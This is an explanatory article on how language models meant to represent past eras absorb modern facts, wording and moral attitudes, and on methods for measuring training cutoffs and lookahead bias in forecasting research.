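# Modern Value Leakage into Language Models Meant to Represent Past Eras

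## How a language model is made to stand for a past era

Modern value leakage is the survival of present-day moral attitudes in a language model that is meant to answer as people of an earlier period would have. The broader term *leakage* covers any feature of a model's output that is there because the model learned from text later than the era it represents, including present-day facts and turns of phrase. Leakage occurs largely because the most fluent language models learned from the modern web, and adapting one to represent 1850 or 1913 costs far less than training a good new model on old books alone. Researchers and hobbyists have tried both approaches, and more than a dozen historical models have appeared since 2023.

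### What training changes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure their training collections in them.) The probabilities come out of arithmetic on the model's parameters, a list of numbers that runs from a few hundred million in a hobbyist's model to many billions in a commercial one. Before training, these numbers are random. A training program then feeds in real text, checks what probability the model gave to each word that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly so as to raise it. For a text of words w₁ to wₙ, training lowers the average, over all positions t, of

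−log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A word with a probability of one half contributes one bit to this average, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand contributes about ten bits.

The result is a *base model*. To generate text, a program picks a next word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model continues whatever text it is given. It extends the opening of a letter, but it may follow a bare question with either an answer or more questions. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans points out that this kind of training teaches a model to imitate text, not to state truths. A base model trained on the sermons and shipping reports of the 1840s therefore gives high probability to what such writers wrote, including their errors and prejudices.

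After this first and longest stage, called pretraining, developers can change a model further. *Continued pretraining* runs the same next-word procedure on more raw text, which for a historical model means period text, writing from the era the model should represent. The parameters change, but they start from the numerical values that modern text gave them. *Fine-tuning* applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller set of chosen examples, often pairs of a prompt and a good answer.

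*Chat training* is the later stage that turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. The example answers usually come from living annotators or a leading commercial model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Language Model from 1913* that either source can bring modern influence into a model whose initial training was free of it. According to their announcement, quoted in Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026), the makers of a model called talkie-1930 took their question-and-answer pairs from reference works printed before 1931.

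In *prompting*, the user puts an instruction, and perhaps some sample passages, before the text the model is to continue. This shifts the model's probabilities for that piece of writing only and does not change its parameters.

### Why researchers want a model of the past

Psychologists cannot survey or experiment on people who have died. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Michael Varnum, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and colleagues proposed training models on historical text and studying the "faux individuals" they produce. In examples quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, researchers might have simulated Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese play the same economic games and compare how much they cooperate, or ask what attitudes to gender roles were typical among medieval Europeans. Varnum and colleagues concede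 that elites wrote most of the surviving text, so the results might not hold for anyone else. Thierry Poibeau, cited in *Chronologic* by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), raises a more basic doubt, that a model of texts need not be a model of the minds that wrote them.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, a group of economic historians in Zurich, are more interested in what people expected to happen. They write in *History LLMs* that a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and that no prompt fully removes the same hindsight from a modern language model. They built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates, and hope to use such models to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back in time. They also write that these models reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably, but their post gives no measurements of this.

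Some questions about the past would need an experiment that nobody can run. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gives the example of the New Woman novel, a kind of fiction that plausibly changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. Nobody can observe those decades without the novels, but a researcher could fine-tune one model with them and another without them, and measure how the two differ.

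Evans also had forecasting and invention in mind. He calls a model *vintage* if its training text stops at a chosen date. In his simplest example, a model whose text ends in 2019 forecasts the years to 2024 and is scored against what happened. An ordinary current model can't be tested this way because its training text already includes the results. Investors call this problem lookahead bias, and several teams have trained families of models with yearly cutoffs to avoid it in financial research. For invention, Evans suggests testing whether a model with a 1989 cutoff could arrive at the web or quantum computing, or whether one with a 1600 cutoff could arrive at Newton's laws.

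Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, made a first attempt at testing forecasting with talkie-1930, a model trained on English text from before 1931. They computed the surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after the cutoff, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also tested vintage models on programming in Python, with a few sample programs to learn from. The answers are very unlikely to have been in the training data, so a success should reflect some ability to generalise. The successes so far are small. In one case, the model turned a program that encodes a message by shifting its letters into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

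How much each kind of leak matters differs among these uses. A forecasting test is worthless if the model has read about the outcome, regardless of the model's values. A study of Edwardian attitudes to marriage could still be valid if the model knew a few facts from 1936, but it would fail if the model's opinions came from 2020, and there would be no wrong date to reveal the problem.

### Three routes and their costs

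The cheapest way to imitate writing from a past era is to prompt a modern model, since the only expense is the fee for the prompt and the response. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, a paragraph from a book published in 1913, told it the year, and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style. They did not find the results convincing. Newer models come much closer to period style, but Underwood and colleagues still found pastiche in 2026.

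A second route is to adapt a modern model by continued pretraining or fine-tuning. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages from books of 1905 to 1914, for $29.50 and without any hardware of their own. An earlier, more playful example is *MonadGPT* (Langlais, 2023), a modern chat model fine-tuned on 11,000 early modern texts in English, French and Latin, with a standing instruction to answer as a seventeenth-century chatbot. When asked to name the planets, it lists six, including the Sun, and then adds the Moon. Langlais warns that some of its answers are in nearly modern English.

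The third route is to train a vintage model from scratch. The 2025 study also did this, training a small model called GPT-1914 only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Training took 90 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and the team put the cost at $1,440, at $2 per processor-hour. That is about 49 times the price of the fine-tune, and the model's prose was less coherent than its sources. The team called this the only one of the three methods with a guarantee against anachronism, but the guarantee depends on every text being dated correctly. Some facts from after the cutoff dates have leaked into later vintage models such as talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM.

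*Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900. Computing time cost about $80, but the project also took three months of daily work, most of it spent finding, dating and cleaning old texts. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that was trained in 21 hours on a single processor. An earlier attempt had failed because the books carried no dates and a simple rule for guessing them produced errors.

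Training a vintage model to write and reason as well as a modern one takes a lot of money. Evans estimates that training a leading model costs more than $200 million and uses perhaps 50 trillion words. That many words from before 1931 are not available at any price. Levine and colleagues had 260 billion tokens for talkie-1930 and estimate they could collect well over a trillion.

To measure how the shortage of text affects results, they trained a *modern twin*, a model with the same design and amount of computation that learned from present-day web text. The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930 closed only about half of the gap, though the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Luo and colleagues compared talkie-1930 with older and newer models on HellaSwag, a test that asks for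 the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, scored 49.8%. That is about level with GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.55 billion parameters), which scored 48.8%, and well below Qwen3-4B (2025, 4 billion parameters), which scored 65.9%. The test's wording explains part of the deficit for some vintage models. When the team rewrote a set of the questions in older prose, the scores of two vintage models rose by about four points and those of both modern models fell.

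The table lists the main historical models. MonadGPT is the only one adapted from an existing model, and it has no historical cutoff because its base model was already trained on text from the modern web.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonadGPT | 7.24 billion | Modern chat model, then 11,000 early modern texts | None | Langlais |
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens of books, 1880–1914 | 1914 | Underwood and colleagues |
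| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion (version 2) | 90 gigabytes of London publications, 1800–1875 | 1875 | Luo and colleagues; Popular Science |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens, nominally pre-1900 | 1900 | *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*; Luo and colleagues |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913–1946 | Luo and colleagues |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | 1913 | Luo and colleagues |
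| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | End of 1930 | Levine and colleagues |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 12,262 books in classical Chinese, 1.28 billion characters | 1840 | Liu |

Each cutoff in this table is the date the model's makers aimed for. For example, the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The developer also made a stricter version.

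Levine and colleagues announced a larger successor to talkie-1930, at about the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and hoped to release it in summer 2026. It does not seem to have appeared. *Chronologic*, from September 2026, tests only the 13-billion-parameter version, and Liu's October survey of the field mentions no other.

Adaptation is the obvious choice for anyone who wants fluent answers on a small budget, but the builders of vintage models distrust it. Hayk Grigorian, the student who made TimeCapsuleLLM, trains from scratch because the earlier information in a fine-tuned model "won't go away", as he says in *College student’s “time travel” AI experiment accidentally outputs real 1834 history*. That is a prediction, and the sample answers on a model card are not enough to confirm or refute it. MonadGPT's list of planets is convincingly out of date, but MonadGPT was adapted from a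 model trained on modern astronomy and may still retain the modern answer. The same doubt applies to its vocabulary and to whatever it would write about slavery or the duties of a wife.

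## What counts as leakage, and what a model of the past should match

The doubt about MonadGPT arises because leakage depends on what caused the output. A feature of a model's output has leaked if it would be absent if the model had not been trained on text from after the era it represents. The same sentence can come from an old book or a new one, so readers often can't tell from the output alone whether it leaked.

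### A comparison between two models

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) defines the leakage of facts for tests in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. The definition compares a model that has read text from after the supposed date of the forecast with an otherwise identical model that has not. The later text need not contain the test question. For example, a model can pick up whether a country entered a recession from later articles about shops, jobs or elections.

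The same comparison works for a turn of phrase or a moral opinion. Since a language model deals in probabilities, the leak also has a size. For a passage *s* in reply to a prompt *q*, one way to write it is

leakage(*s*) = log₂ p_full(*s* | *q*) − log₂ p_clean(*s* | *q*)

where the full model has read later text and the clean one has not. If the full model gives an answer a probability of 1/2 and the clean model gives it 1/64, later text has added five bits. The number can also be negative. A slur that was common in 1850 may be very improbable for a model that has read the modern web, and its absence is as much a leak as the presence of a modern phrase.

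The clean model hardly ever exists. Talkie-1930 and its modern twin come close, but the twin was trained on web text instead of old text, so the two differ in more than the dates of their sources. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor machine transcription and a different mix of subjects explain part of talkie's lower scores. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

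Without a clean model, researchers cannot determine the size of a leak from scores alone. Zhang and Stadie prove this for forecasts, which they grade by squared error, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible. Suppose a model's average error on events before its cutoff is 0.1. Without leakage, the error could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Leakage could therefore have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.9, and testing the model on more questions would not narrow that range.

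The usual check compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff, but a model can legitimately know more about the period near its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as memorised answers. Four of five leading commercial models failed such a check even though the answers to its questions emerged only after their training had ended. Zhang and Stadie propose using outside information, such as a known cutoff or a second model that is clean for the period. Their proof does not cover opinions, but opinions pose a similar difficulty.

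### Errors, foresight and John Stuart Mill

Some wrong answers are not leakage. When asked who the current president of the United States is, talkie-1930 has answered Buchanan, with Lincoln likely to succeed him. That is about seventy years out of date for a model of 1930, but all of it could have come from an 1860 newspaper. Leakage and error can occur together. When asked about the president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, information that no text from 1930 could have supplied. It also dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, two years late.

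A correct answer about the era may also come from leakage. Luo and colleagues point out that a model might know of an event from before its cutoff only because a modern account of it got into the training text. A search for anachronisms would miss such an answer because it contains none.

Foresight is harder to separate from hindsight. In 1861 J. G. Barnard, a US Army engineer, discussed whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. He wrote that rifled guns were "destined to play an important part hereafter", which turned out to be right. *Chronologic*, a test of how well models write as people of the past, compares his words with a modern model's version of the same passage, in which rifled guns were "destined to eventually supersede" the others. Both passages look ahead, but Underwood and colleagues rejected the model's because it predicted the outcome too confidently.

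Opinions that sound modern raise the same problem, but there is no later event to check them against. In *The Subjection of Women*, published in 1869, the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the legal subordination of women to men was wrong in itself and should be replaced by full equality. An answer supporting equality in marriage from a model of 1869 may therefore reproduce Mill's views. A leak would show in the proportion of such answers. If nine in ten answers from a model meant to represent the ordinary English journalism of that year agree with Mill, later text is the most likely cause, although any one of those answers could be authentic.

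### Facts, word senses, style and attitudes

Leakage can occur in four layers of a text. The factual layer is the easiest to check, as with Roosevelt's laws, and it includes what people of the time got wrong. For their 2025 study of anachronism, Underwood and colleagues chose period passages on topics that people now understand differently, including an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri. Doctors now trace the disease to a poor diet, but many writers then blamed a fungus. A model of 1910 that confidently gives the modern explanation probably misrepresents what people believed in 1910.

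The second layer is the meaning of words. In 1900 a *computer* was a person who did calculations, and *to broadcast* usually meant to scatter seed. A model that uses only words found in old dictionaries can still give them modern senses. This kind of leak matters most to linguists who train models on different periods to find out when meanings changed. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. If every model in the series has already learned the modern sense of a word, comparing the models won't reveal the change.

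Leakage in style is subtler. *Chronologic* quotes a medical textbook of 1888: "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A present-day model wrote that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. All of the model's words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" is rare before 1960. Underwood and colleagues argue that the difference affects meaning, because "real cause" implies that there is one cause and "primary driver" does not.

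The fourth layer, attitudes, covers what a text approves of, condemns or takes for granted. Underwood and colleagues note that early twentieth-century descriptions of places outside Europe tend to include generalisations about race. If a modern model describes the same port or market in period prose but omits those generalisations, it has leaked a modern attitude. There is no agreed standard for how much generalisation the model should include. The experts who judged such passages for the study had to ask themselves, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

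A model can be free of leakage in one layer and not in another, partly because the usual precautions act on one layer at a time. A filter that removes documents mentioning later events takes out later facts, but it keeps a 1990s introduction to a Victorian novel if the introduction mentions nothing recent. Luo and colleagues consider it insufficient to remove explicit references to later facts from chat training examples, because the wording of the examples is itself modern. After chat training, an early version of talkie wrote in the style of web listicles, which could have happened without any later facts leaking in.

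Luo and colleagues limited each example answer for TypewriterLM to words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This works well for keeping out modern vocabulary, but old words can still express a new opinion. For example, a reader in 1800 would know every word in "A wife should keep her own wages". The team acknowledges that TypewriterLM may contain social values from after 1913 that their tests did not catch, and that finding them would require eliciting particular answers and judging each one.

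The layers also differ in how much text it takes to contaminate them. A handful of documents can give a model a fact it would otherwise lack. Style and attitudes are visible in the wordings and judgments a model tends to produce over thousands of sentences, so a few stray pages should barely change them. A vintage model with one leaked fact about 1936 therefore need not have the outlook of 1936. Inferring a period outlook from the absence of later facts is even less reliable, because an adapted model that never mentions anything after 1913 may simply have learned which subjects to avoid.

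### When the output is too old-fashioned

Later text can also lead a model to exaggerate how different the past was. GPT-6-Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, usually matches the style of a requested date to within about four years, as estimated by an automatic dating model. But when Underwood and colleagues read the answers of such recent models, they found that the models overdo the features of old prose that depart from today's norms. In the models' nineteenth-century fiction, characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women become exaggeratedly pious. The team calls this "Wardour Street" colouring, after a Victorian nickname for fake-antique English, which referred to a London street known for reproduction furniture.

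The likely reason is that a modern model has learned about the nineteenth century both from books written at the time and from later novels, films and parodies about it. The later works emphasize what now seems quaint or shocking. Caricature learned from them is leakage by definition, since a model trained without them would not produce it. However, Underwood and colleagues did not trace the excess to particular training texts, so this explanation fits but remains untested. Not every "thee" is a sign of leakage, since Quakers used the word, and so did William Morris in his Victorian translation of the *Odyssey*, which the nickname was coined to mock.

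Models transcribing old books can make the text too modern and too archaic on the same pages. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko (2025) asked 11 models to transcribe 1,030 pages of Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The pages showed the correct text, so any change of period came from the models. They replaced old letters with modern ones, keeping the letter ї, common in the earlier books, in at most 30% of cases. Some models also inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great had abolished by 1710. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this most, inserting about one per document.

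Levchenko concludes that the models treat the whole past as a single space labelled "old", and that they can't learn to do better unless their training text carries dates. The first conclusion fits the errors of at least some of the models. The second goes beyond the results, because Claude 3.7 inserted no medieval letters and three other models inserted almost none.

Attitudes can be distorted in the same way, and the distortion would be easy to miss. Underwood and colleagues write that a model asked for a "Victorian" view will produce stilted references to propriety, although people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now. If a model's sternness about divorce and contempt for foreigners go beyond anything in the period's own books, they too come from the present, but a researcher worried about modern values might be reassured by them.

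### Texts, minds or a single standpoint

Removing every trace of later text would not settle what the model should match. The Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD*, an advertisement for a project on "simulating the dead", presents historical models as a way to simulate the psychological responses of people in the past. Thierry Poibeau rejects that goal in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026). He argues that such a model captures the structure of surviving texts, and that literacy, genre and preservation determined which texts survived. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, claims about discourse and claims about populations. For marriage in the 1850s, these might be claims about how surviving novels describe wives, which arguments over divorce appeared in public debate, and what married people believed.

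Historians have always inferred beliefs from biased documents, which could be offered as a defense of the more ambitious aim. But historians can compare a diary with a court record and ask who wrote each and why, whereas a model merges its sources into one set of probabilities and cannot reliably show which of them produced an answer. *Success Without Measure* (Devereaux, 2026) adds that the methods which turn old texts into scores also limit the evidence for judging whether the scores are right. A model might predict missing sentences in Victorian books perfectly without showing whether the books reflected what most Victorians thought. Opinion polls would be an independent check, but scientific polling began only in the 1930s.

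Poibeau's objection therefore holds against claims about whole populations, and some builders of these models partly agree with it. Göttlich and colleagues describe their models as condensations of the archives that happened to survive, and warn that the models may reproduce colonial hierarchies. The objection is separate from leakage, since a model without any leakage would have the same fault. Social historians have since reconstructed the lives of labourers who wrote nothing, and a model trained on this later work might describe those labourers better than any vintage model could, though its description would still count as leakage.

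The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie-1930 before its release, doubts that it represents even a particular time. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), he reports asking 100 separate instances of the model what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. He calls talkie a free-floating index of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century ideas rather than a reliable voice of 1930. This can happen without leakage, since the training text covers every year from 1800 to 1930.

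Breen's question tests which period the model defaults to when the user gives no date. He suspects that chat training, whose materials included an etiquette book from 1859, strongly affected that default, and he thinks the underlying base model contains good knowledge of the 1920s. The chat version does better when the prompt gives a date and a setting, though in *Chronologic* its prose was about 13 years too modern on average. A user can therefore steer talkie roughly towards a decade but should not expect it to default to 1930. Breen also warns against asking such a model about anyone's private feelings. He would use it to explore a period's "mental furniture", the assumptions and authorities that its writers relied on without thinking. In Poibeau's terms, that is a claim about discourse.

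Polay, Farr and Jack made a harsher criticism in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, published in July 2026 on the Canadian site Active History. They argue that talkie's sources are probably dominated by white, male, elite writers and that the chatbot presents those writers' views as the voice of 1930. One of talkie's answers to them was that it would not let a black professor teach a child, and another was that women are intellectually inferior to men. A casual user, they write, has no reason to doubt that the second answer was a generally accepted view of the time. Farr had discussed sources with two of talkie's developers months earlier and felt that they ignored her concerns, so she is not a neutral observer.

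The developers have not published their list of texts, so the claim about its make-up is an inference, though Breen's results support it. When he asked 70 instances of the model about themselves, most described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician or journalist. But Mill was also an elite man in London, and he denied that anyone had shown women to be less intelligent. Even a narrow archive contains disagreement, and a chatbot that returns one confident answer hides it. Asking the same question many times and reporting the spread of answers would reveal some of that disagreement, but not the views of people who never got into print. Polay and colleagues say that the handwritten and multilingual sources needed for a fuller archive are not yet machine-readable.

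They also fault the developers for leaving out the guardrails that companies usually add in later training. These would teach talkie to refuse or soften answers by the standards of 2026, deliberately leaking present-day attitudes into it. That would spoil the model as evidence about 1930, though it may be a reasonable choice for a public chatbot. The critics' other suggestion, a notice telling users that an answer is at best one narrow perspective, would not change the model's probabilities.

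A model could also aim to match a single standpoint. Underwood and colleagues ask a model to write as a particular kind of author at a particular time, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and compare the result with what such authors published. One of their questions concerns Thomas Babington Macaulay, the British official whose 1835 memorandum promoted English education in India. A government commission of 1882 wrote that his advocacy had decided the matter. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, well before Macaulay. Both answers are authentic, but a model writing as one of these authors would be wrong to give the other's answer.

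This target is narrower than representing a whole era, and researchers can check it because a real text exists for comparison. It also makes leakage of attitudes easier to define. Almost every view had some defender in 1869, so asking whether a view existed then is too loose a test. A stricter test is whether a writer with this background would have expressed it in this kind of publication, which evidence can sometimes settle. However, this target covers only standpoints that reached print.

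### Gadamer and the aim of zero leakage

A tradition in philosophy holds that no one can understand the past without modern influence, which everyone in these disputes treats as something to limit. Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher, argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that every reader has a *horizon*, the range of what a person can see and take for granted from their place in history. An old text has a different horizon, and readers cannot step out of their own into it. They understand the text when the two horizons meet and their own assumptions shift, which Gadamer called a fusion of horizons.

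Underwood and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to suggest that some anachronism may be unavoidable. No authentic record exists of a conversation between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914, so any model that holds one has to give up some authenticity. In 2026, the best commercial models still wrote pastiche, but they could usually identify what was weak in their failed answers. Underwood and colleagues now think that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reason about the difference between past and present, rather than from models built without knowledge of the present.

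This argument is persuasive for chatbots. Someone who asks a model of 1850 about "gender roles" is using a phrase that no one in 1850 would have understood, so either the model has learned the modern meaning or somebody has to reword the question. The argument is much less persuasive for measurement. Gadamer was writing about people who interpret, and a researcher who reads probabilities off a vintage model can interpret them without the model's help. If the aim is to find out whether a text from 1913 made a war seem likely, or what the New Woman novels changed, later knowledge inside the model only confuses the result. Zero leakage is still a sensible goal for measurement, even if nobody fully reaches it.

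All of a reflective chatbot's answers, even the good ones, depend on later text, so it always leaks under the counterfactual definition. It therefore has to meet a different standard, and the one that matters to its users is whether its answers contain anachronisms. Researchers can check its facts and style fairly directly against dated books. To check its attitudes, they need to know who held a view and how common it was, and surviving archives are poor evidence of either.

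## Finding the date at which a model's knowledge ends

A model that has read nothing from after 1913 should do much worse on events of the 1920s than on those of the 1890s. A researcher can check this without seeing the training text. Most methods for checking come from studies of present-day models, whose published cutoff dates are less exact than they look.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is usually the date its developer stopped gathering text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's knowledge can match a much earlier date. It defined the *effective cutoff* separately for each source, such as Wikipedia or a newspaper, as the date of the version that fits the model best.

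To find the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured the perplexity of the opening of each version. Perplexity is two raised to the power of the average surprisal per token, in bits. A model trained on many copies of one version of an article gives that version's wording a higher probability than earlier or later wordings. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

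For three models trained on an open collection called the Pile, the low point fell in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. For RedPajama, an open model whose training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, it fell in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found two causes of this gap. A web crawl made in 2023 contains many pages that are years old, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies that differ by only a few characters. As a result, over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023. The developers of FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because other websites had copied its articles.

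These effective cutoffs were too early, which is a problem for someone who wants current tax advice. The builder of a historical model is concerned about text that is too late. The low point of a perplexity curve is a poor guide to such text because it marks the date the training data most resembles, which can be long before the date of the last document. A model with a 1913 cutoff could fit the 1890s best and still have been trained on a report from 1964. Builders therefore need one test to find where most of the text ends and another to find a few late documents.

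*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that companies publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not to guarantee that a model knows nothing later. A model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. Asking the model for its cutoff is no more reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the dates given by developers, the dates given by models, and the dates at which measured knowledge drops. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave January 2025, the model gave April 2024, and the test found drops in February 2023 and December 2024.

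Some recent stated dates are much closer to the measured ones. In *FinCutBench* (2026), the measured and stated dates for Google's Gemini are both March 2026. Anthropic publishes two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data. The measured date is February 2025, so its training data extends five months past its effective cutoff.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, describe a simpler test based on grammar. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", changed the year, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is less probable. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average,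 compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. All 13 models were modern, but the test should also work on vintage models because it doesn't require a list of events or a model that can answer questions.

The team also asked models directly what year it was. Two base models from the OLMo 2 family gave scattered answers. After chat training, their answers converged on the most common year in the chat examples. This supports Benjamin Breen's suspicion that talkie-1930's typical answer, around 1860, came largely from its chat training.

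### Lookahead bias and the models built to avoid it

Economists need to know a model's cutoff when they test its forecasts on past data. To define lookahead bias precisely, Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, split an outcome Y into two parts:

Y = μ(X; I) + ε

Here X is the text given to the forecaster, I is the information available at the time, μ is the best possible forecast from X and I, and ε is the remainder that nobody could have foreseen. A model's forecasts have *lookahead bias* if they are correlated with ε.

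In their main example, Sarkar and Vafa used Llama 2, a Meta model trained on text up to 2022. They gave it part of a September 2019 earnings call by the video company Zoom and asked for the risks facing the company in 2020. The model's list included the "COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase that did not exist at the time of the call. They repeated this with 1,000 calls by various companies from the autumn of 2019, telling the model each time to consider only information up to the call. It still named COVID-19 in 6.8% of its answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction.

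A mention of an unnamed pandemic would prove little by itself, since a careful analyst might have listed one as a risk in 2019. The researchers therefore ran the same test on calls from 2018. The terms "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the risk lists for 2019 and 8.0% of those for 2020. The researchers also asked the model to pick winners in US House elections from the candidates' biographies. Even in very close races, which economists usually treat as unpredictable, the model was right 70 to 80% of the time.

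Hiding the names and dates did not solve the problem. When the researchers removed a company's name from its call, GPT-4 could still identify the company 70% of the time. With the dates removed, its guesses at the year had a 0.79 correlation with the true year.

Sarkar and Vafa stress that a 2019 forecast that names COVID-19 proves a leak, but the absence of the name does not prove that the forecast is clean. They also describe a bias that can occur even when every training document predates the cutoff. A model trained only on old news about companies that still exist today will be too optimistic about companies in general. Old books that later readers thought worth keeping could distort a historical model in the same way. Because no later text is involved, this bias is not leakage as defined earlier, and no test of a cutoff would detect it.

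A sudden drop in forecasting skill at the cutoff is also evidence of lookahead bias. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told models to ignore what they knew about events before their cutoffs. The models' average squared error was 0.11 on those events and 0.24 on later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same questions, so the later ones were hardly more difficult. The drop also came at different dates for different models, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The human scores do not fully answer Zhang and Stadie's objection that a model may legitimately know more about the period just before its cutoff, but that advantage should fade gradually.

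Model families with a separate model for each cutoff year avoid the problem. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced an early one, ChronoGPT. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added chat versions, the earliest of which learned only from text available by 1999. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving a copy after each year's text.

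These teams have an advantage over anyone working with old books because web collections record when a program fetched each page, and a page cannot be newer than that date. Filtering by fetch date may misdate a page from the 1990s as 2015, but it will keep pages from 2016 out of the 2015 model.

An early cutoff lowers test scores little when training text is this plentiful. The average scores of the DatedGPT chat models range only from 39.4 to 41.8 across the twelve cutoffs. Kelly and colleagues' largest 2024 model averages 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, against 69.2% for Google's similarly sized Gemma-3-4B. A missing decade of text can't explain that gap, because the 2024 model's training data included web text up to the end of that year.

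Families like these also make it possible to measure lookahead bias directly. Yan and colleagues had their models label 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. For each headline, they compared the label from a model whose training text ended the year before with the label from the 2024 model, whose text covered the aftermath. The difference between the labels helped predict the next day's return. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference was associated with an extra 26.4 basis points of return, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The same calculation found no significant effect for ChronoGPT, which Yan and colleagues link to its weak overall performance. A model that can barely judge headlines gains little from training on text about their consequences, so its results appear free of lookahead bias.

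### Surprisal before and after the cutoff

Yan and colleagues checked their cutoffs with a version of Cheng and colleagues' method. The perplexity of company news headlines reached its low point around each model's cutoff and then rose steadily. The tests of vintage models look for the same rise over a much longer period. Luo and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect short descriptions of dated events from long before the cutoff to long after it.
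2. Put each description into the same template, which asks what the model thinks about the event, describes it and states the year.
3. Add up the surprisal of all the tokens in the description and the year. The opening question is only there as context and does not count.
4. Divide by the length of the scored text.
5. Average the results for each decade, and compare them with those of a modern model.

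The result is in bits per byte:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × B)

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is minus the sum of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. Dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits, and dividing by B, the length of the scored text in bytes, gives bits per byte. Each ordinary letter or space is one byte. A 60-byte description with an NLL of 50 scores 50 / (0.693 × 60), or about 1.20 bits per byte. Models split words into tokens differently, so scores per token would not be comparable between them.

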